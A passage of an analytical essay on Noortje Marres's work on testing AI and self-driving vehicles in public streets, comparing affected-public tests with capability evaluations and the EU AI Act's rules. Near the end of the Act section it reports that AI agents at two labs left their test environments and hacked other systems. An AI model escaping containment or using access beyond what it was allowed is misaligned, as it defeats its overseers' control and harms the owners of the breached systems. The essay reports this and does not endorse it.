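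Marres's next site was a real road network. TransportXtra's *Midlands prepares for CAV testbed trials* (2018) describes the plan for Midlands Future Mobility, a testbed on fifty miles of public road in Birmingham, Solihull and Coventry, with £17.6 million from the government's innovation agency and about £8 million from partners. Warwick Manufacturing Group, the engineering department that housed the simulator, led the consortium. By 2020 the route had grown to more than 300 kilometres, according to Muir's *Further real-world AV testing begins in the UK* (2020).

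Marres interviewed twelve British experts on automated vehicles in 2022 and 2023. In her 2025 article, she answered "no and yes" to whether such trials test society. She compares the views of experts with those of residents, artists and researchers who joined listening walks through the testbed and paid attention to what it is like to be in a test street. Marres concludes that the testbed does not let anyone explore how people in the region might want to travel in future, though fieldwork there can help to work out what this would require. Some experts could imagine testing social aspects only in a simulator. Their view is a little awkward for her argument, since she had once gone to a simulator for the same purpose, because it allowed people to raise issues that no existing trial would show them.

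### Looking for AI in the street

The largest of these projects, AI in the Street, set up what its researchers called "observatories" in Cambridge, Coventry, Edinburgh, London and Logan, Australia, in the summer of 2024. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) describes small groups of local people who walked the streets looking for AI, drew maps or gave interviews. It doesn't give a total number of participants, but AI in the Street's *Coventry Observatory* thanks twelve people by first name. These walkers followed Holyhead Road, a busy residential street in the Midlands testbed, using worksheets, their own eyes and ears, and a phone app that picked up wireless signals.

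The walkers found plenty of sensors, cameras and boxes but little to indicate what they were for. One participant said that the cameras on the lampposts were literally above people's heads and communicated "with elsewhere". Several pieces of equipment no longer seemed to work. The street had official notices, including one about the planning application for the testbed, but the walkers felt that such notices were orders that left no room for a reply. In Cambridge, a notice about AI-enabled cameras hung at standing eye level, too high for a person in a wheelchair to read.

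Taylor and colleagues call this a reciprocity deficit. They draw on the urbanist Jane Jacobs, who argued in the 1960s that casual mutual observation, or "eyes on the street", sustains trust in a neighbourhood. Passers-by can see a shopkeeper who watches the pavement and ask what she is looking at, but people under a lamppost sensor cannot see who is watching them or ask why.

The trials provide good evidence that people found AI hard to identify, but weaker evidence of what AI did to the street. Several walkers in Coventry spoke of being watched, but according to the project's own account, some of the devices were not there for surveillance, such as smart traffic lights that exchange signals with cars to slow them down. In Edinburgh, people talked about card readers, loyalty cards and a camera pointing at an electronic billboard, none of which needs AI. People may therefore have been complaining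 about commercial and municipal technology in general.

The change in relations was easier to see in Logan, where Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tested its service. Many residents were pleased to order coffee from local shops by drone. After the trial, Wing made exclusive partnerships with major chains, and small businesses disappeared from the service. A test of whether a drone can deliver coffee safely would not have detected this change, which resulted from a business decision. Participants in several cities still wanted AI, but on different terms. They suggested that it might support sustainable transport or make streets easier for disabled people to use.

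Marres is using the word "deficit" again, after arguing in 2020 that diagnosing one was no longer enough. The new deficit lies between the equipment and the people near it, whereas Woolgar and Suchman found theirs in the design of the machine. Marres has also become less hopeful. In 2020 she thought better protocols could turn street trials into tests of society. The University of Cambridge's *No such thing as society?* (2025), the abstract of a talk she gave that December, says AI "lacks a social interface in the street" and describes contemporary AI as withdrawing from social arrangements.

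### Cars without fences

The fieldwork on fences and marshals concerns prototypes that are now eight to ten years old. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers across London in supervised self-driving cars. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, with a licensed driver behind the wheel ready to intervene. The cars have no closed route and travel through what *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes as a maze of cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians.

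Since May 2026, Britain has had a legal route to services without a driver. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Uber and Wayve instead licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a driver. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on technical problems, infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle in City Hall. The West Midlands also relies on staff. Transport for West Midlands' *Solihull and Coventry Autonomous Link Evolution* (2025) lists three shuttles and at least five safety operators.

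Marres's finding that trials push people aside with fences and marshals does not apply to the London cars. An engineer could fairly reply that the early precautions were temporary and that the vehicles can now drive in ordinary traffic. Her question about relations still applies, though, and it will matter more once the cars have no driver. At present, a pedestrian who is unsure what the car will do can look at the person behind the wheel, and a police officer can speak to that person. In the conversation with Sormani, Marres recalled a video from San Francisco that the researcher Jack Stilgoe had mentioned to make this point. In the video, which is only one anecdote, a policeman on a street without fences walks around an empty, wrongly parked car and finds no one to fine and no phone number to call.

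British research on the subject has grown in scale but is still mostly about interaction. A study of 281 people that Coventry University (2025) led with an Australian partner found that pedestrians consider the slope of the road, the weather, and the type and distance of the vehicle before they cross in front of an automated vehicle. The sample was much larger than Marres's small groups, and the findings could help prevent accidents, but they don't show whether people begin to avoid a street, or stop expecting cars to give way, once automated vehicles are common there. Researchers could find out by counting who uses a street before the service arrives and again a year later, and London's one-year trial would have been a good opportunity to start.

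## Testing by affected publics and testing for technical safety

A before-and-after count can show that people have begun to avoid a street, but someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable. Marres wants the people who live with a technology to make that judgment. In 2025 she took up the Durkheim test, an idea of the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star, for this purpose.

### Star's alternative to the Turing test

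In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Star (1989), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions*, thought that AI researchers were using a psychological picture of intelligence and needed a social one. She proposed replacing the Turing test with a "Durkheim test", named after Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who saw society as more than a sum of individuals. In this test, a community uses a system in its work, modifies it, and judges it by whether it helps the community meet its goals. The system must also serve members who see the same work differently. For example, a program that wrote flawless hospital rotas might fail if it stopped night nurses from swapping shifts.

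*The Durkheim Test*, an online entry in the You On AI Field Guide, turns Star's idea into a list of questions, such as whether a system strengthens or weakens a community's bonds and whether it spreads or concentrates capability. These questions are useful, but a community might knowingly choose a system that weakens its bonds. The entry also applies the test to the AI tools of 2025 and finds that they tend to weaken social bonds. This rather defeats the purpose of Star's test, in which the community is supposed to judge the system.

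Marres and Sormani count Star among the critics who found AI research too rationalist and individualist. In her NCRM (2024) lecture, for Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, Marres objected to judging AI by its equivalence to humans. She argued that this standard is built into the common definition of AI as machines doing tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Accuracy tests keep the standard by scoring humans and machines on the same scale. Her lecture was about using chatbots in social research, but her argument also explains the appeal of a test that ignores how closely a machine resembles a person.

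When Marres moves the test from the workplace to the street, the people affected set the criteria and judge how the technology affects their dealings with one another. A vehicle that performs as its engineers intended can therefore fail their test. An ordinary consultation may not allow for that result. *Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on public dialogue about self-driving vehicles, describes a dominant model in which organisers expect awareness to lead to acceptance and then to adoption, and treat people as users rather than citizens. Organisers who expect acceptance are likely to interpret refusal as a need for more information.

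### Cardboard, plasticine and disagreement

A community cannot judge AI by its own aims until its members know where they disagree. Gobbo, Marres and colleagues describe a workshop method for identifying these disagreements in *The Shape-Shifter* (2026). In March 2023, they gathered 35 people from universities, government, industry, advocacy groups and the arts in London, divided them into groups of five to seven, and gave each group one public controversy about AI. One controversy was about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending and that journalists had found to be racially biased. The others were about DeepMind's use of hospital records, software that guessed sexual orientation from faces, bias in large language models, and whether deep learning could do what AI researchers claimed.

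The groups rated each controversy on five scales: how serious the harm was, whether experts or the public took part, whether it was local or global, whether few or many people held power, and how hard it would be to solve. To give a rating, a participant cut a strip of cardboard to length, wrote a reason on it and stacked it on a nail. Each group then agreed on one thicker strip per scale. Finally, the groups used plasticine to model the controversy as they would like it to be.

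All five groups thought power lay with a few actors, and many, though not all, thought experts dominated the debate. Most placed their controversy at both the local and global ends of the scale, and one group bent its strip into a horseshoe to show this. Some participants rebelled against the method. A member of the COMPAS group asked the moderator to chop a strip into small pieces to protest who gets to participate, and the group talked about pulling down its finished stack like a statue. Gobbo and colleagues treat such departures from the method as contributions to the evaluation, which is generous but makes it hard to tell what would count as a failed workshop.

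The method seems good at drawing out disagreement. It was not a Durkheim test, because the participants were experts on AI and society judging debates, rather than people judging a system they lived with. Gobbo and colleagues also merged being "affected" and being "concerned" into a single scale so that participants could define the terms themselves, but Dewey's idea of a public depends on distinguishing the two. A patient is affected when a hospital shares her records, even if she never learns of it, while a campaigner who was never a patient there may still be concerned.

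### What capability evaluators measure

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, often to help decide whether it is safe to release. *The Shape-Shifter* mentions such matters only in passing, saying that media discourse often exaggerates AI's capabilities, both for delivering promised benefits and for "causing existential harms", and that hype distracts from less spectacular damage. Marres (2026) sounds more alarmed in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?*. She warns that AI may hollow out society by dismantling the conditions in which people govern themselves and learn collectively. She cites computer scientists who fear that AI will saturate the channels for public participation, and that governments will give model developers authority over norms by buying their systems. She does not discuss capability evaluation in that essay, and the comparison that follows is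 not hers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These results make it hard to argue that claims about AI's capabilities are mostly exaggerated, though an argument for existential harm needs further premises.

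In its time horizons, METR can use human working time to gauge how hard a task is without assuming that a model works as a person does. Although this comparison looks like the equivalence that Marres criticises, her criticism applies more strongly to anyone who infers from a time horizon that the model could take over a person's job. The job includes dealings with colleagues that the tasks may leave out.

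Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people and models together in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The models date from mid-2025 and are now well out of date, and the result does not prove that the help had no effect. As a method, though, the trial falls between METR's measurements and the Durkheim test.

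| | METR's time horizon | Hong and colleagues' trial | Durkheim test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A model's performance on set tasks | Novices working with or without a model's help | Relations among people who live with a technology |
| Place | An environment that evaluators control | A real laboratory | The street, ward or workplace |
| Who sets the standard | Evaluators | Researchers | The people affected |
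| What the result can help decide | Whether to release a model or add safeguards | Whether a model makes a hazard worse in novices' hands | Whether a technology stays, and on what terms |

Some researchers who publish at computing conferences also doubt that evaluators alone should set the standard. In *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), Grill argues that companies with a stake in a model's success also control much of the testing. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in 2023, it presented a score of 90 per cent on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects as the model's "general" capability. Grill adds that users partly create a model's capabilities. For instance, users found that promising a chatbot a tip could improve its answers.

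The conflict of interest is smaller when an outside organisation such as METR chooses the tasks. The point about users still holds, and it matters to safety evaluators too, because clumsy prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed a broader scheme in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They would evaluate a model's capabilities, then how people interact with it, and then its effects on the wider systems in which people use it, such as the economy. This covers much of what Marres finds missing from trials, but it does not by itself give the people affected any authority over the criteria.

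### A shuttle and 300 cyclists

To see how the tests differ, suppose that a driverless shuttle completes 1,000 runs along a riverside path in 50 days without a collision. To make room for the shuttle, the council closes the path to the 300 cyclists who use it daily.

Engineers would report no collisions in 1,000 runs, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If every run carries the same independent risk *p* of a collision, the chance of 1,000 runs without one is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with as many as three collisions per 1,000 runs, or about one every 17 days. The runs also took place on a path without cyclists, so they provide little evidence of how the shuttle would behave among them.

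The report would omit 15,000 displaced cycle journeys. If each detour takes four minutes, the cyclists lose 1,000 hours in total. Researchers could measure the shuttle's effect on travel with a trial closer to that of Hong and colleagues, by running it on randomly chosen days and counting how many people cycle, drive or stay at home. They would then know the size of the effect, but not whether it was fair to accept it in return for the service.

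In a Durkheim test, cyclists, passengers and residents would decide that together. They might learn that the shuttle lets some elderly people reach a clinic on their own, and ask the council to move the route instead of ending the service. They would have no way to notice a braking fault that occurs once in 5,000 runs. There is also about an 82 per cent chance that the fault would not occur in the 1,000 runs, but engineers can search for such faults in simulation.

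The example also shows a difficulty in combining Star's test with Marres's theory. It works best where a community already shares some goals. The cyclists and the passengers form an issue public in Marres's sense because their interests conflict, so they may have no common aim by which to judge the shuttle.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act now regulates some tests in public places, though not in Britain. Under *Article 60*, companies may test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions if they follow a plan, approved by a national authority, that sets out the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. The article covers systems for uses such as recruitment and policing, along with some regulated products, and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment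 provisions*. *Article 61* (2024) requires companies to explain the test's purpose, conditions and any inconvenience to the "subjects of testing", and to obtain their freely given, informed consent before they take part.

The 2024 Act's consent requirement protects bystanders only if they count as subjects. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which clearly includes a volunteer but may not include someone who walks past a camera. If passers-by do count, a company would have to stop everyone in the street to ask for consent. The Act also lets police forces test without consent where asking would prevent the test, provided that the test has no negative effect on the subjects and the police delete the subjects' data afterwards.

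The cyclists in the example would have even less to rely on. Road vehicles belong to a group of products that the EU AI Act treats separately. The Act's *Article 60a*, which legislators added in July 2026, lets member states allow real-world tests of these vehicles under national frameworks. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the provisions that apply to this group of products, and Article 61 is not among them. Any duty to ask the cyclists would have to come from Article 60a's conditions, a national framework or other law. The stated purpose of such tests is to check whether the system meets the Act's technical and organisational requirements. Testers must also protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but the loss of a convenient path would rarely count as a breach of that duty. The law largely reproduces the pattern that Marres criticises in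 the protocols of street trials.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the Act not only regulates experiments but also determines where they happen, whose knowledge counts and who bears the uncertainty. The timetable lends this some support, since companies can already test under Article 60, while most duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. However, the Act limits its exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a company cannot avoid the rules by calling its product a beta version. Closed tests can also affect systems outside them. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had left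 test environments and hacked other systems.

### Objections to testing by affected publics

A residents' meeting could not have produced METR's figures. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, an evaluator can discover this before release, whereas the patients will find out only after the break-in. Marres's best reply would be that affected people can help choose which harms evaluators look for and decide what to do about the results, without doing the measuring themselves. The trial with laboratory novices supports part of this reply, since testing a model's knowledge of biology does not show what people will manage to do with it. Even then, a developer with a possibly dangerous model must rely on specialists, who may have good reason to keep the details of their tests secret. Citizens cannot judge those details themselves, though they can insist that someone independent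 of the developer sees them.

The theory of issue publics is also hard to apply to a danger that threatens everyone. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus could reach anybody, and an official could not tell whom to consult from a public of eight billion people. Fallout from nuclear tests is the best counterexample, because it reached the whole world but the parents of St. Louis still formed a public around their own children's teeth. They could do so because the harm was gradual and left a trace they could measure, whereas a sudden catastrophe would give people no such opportunity.

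The hollowing out of society that Marres fears would at least be gradual, so people might organise against it in time. But if AI weakens people's ability to govern themselves, it also weakens the community that her proposal relies on to conduct the Durkheim test. A community might approve of a technology because it has already lost the habits and institutions that would have let it object. Outside measurements, such as how many people still attend council meetings or answer consultations themselves, would then be a useful check on the community's verdict.

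Engineers may object that the Durkheim test has no pass mark, so an operator can describe every complaint as a teething problem, and opponents can demand more after each concession. But a time horizon has no pass mark either. Knowing that a model can do 27 hours of skilled work does not settle whether to release it. Someone has to choose a threshold on other grounds, and affected people can do that too. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) recommends that evaluators define a contested concept explicitly before building an instrument to measure it, so that people with other kinds of expertise can dispute the definition. The deliberately vague scales of the shape-shifter workshop could help evaluators first find out which concepts people contest.

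In the shuttle example, residents might agree before the first run that the service must move if the average detour exceeds two minutes, or if the number of people cycling falls by a tenth. Engineers could then measure both as routinely as they count collisions. If cyclists and passengers could not agree on these limits, the elected council would have to set them.
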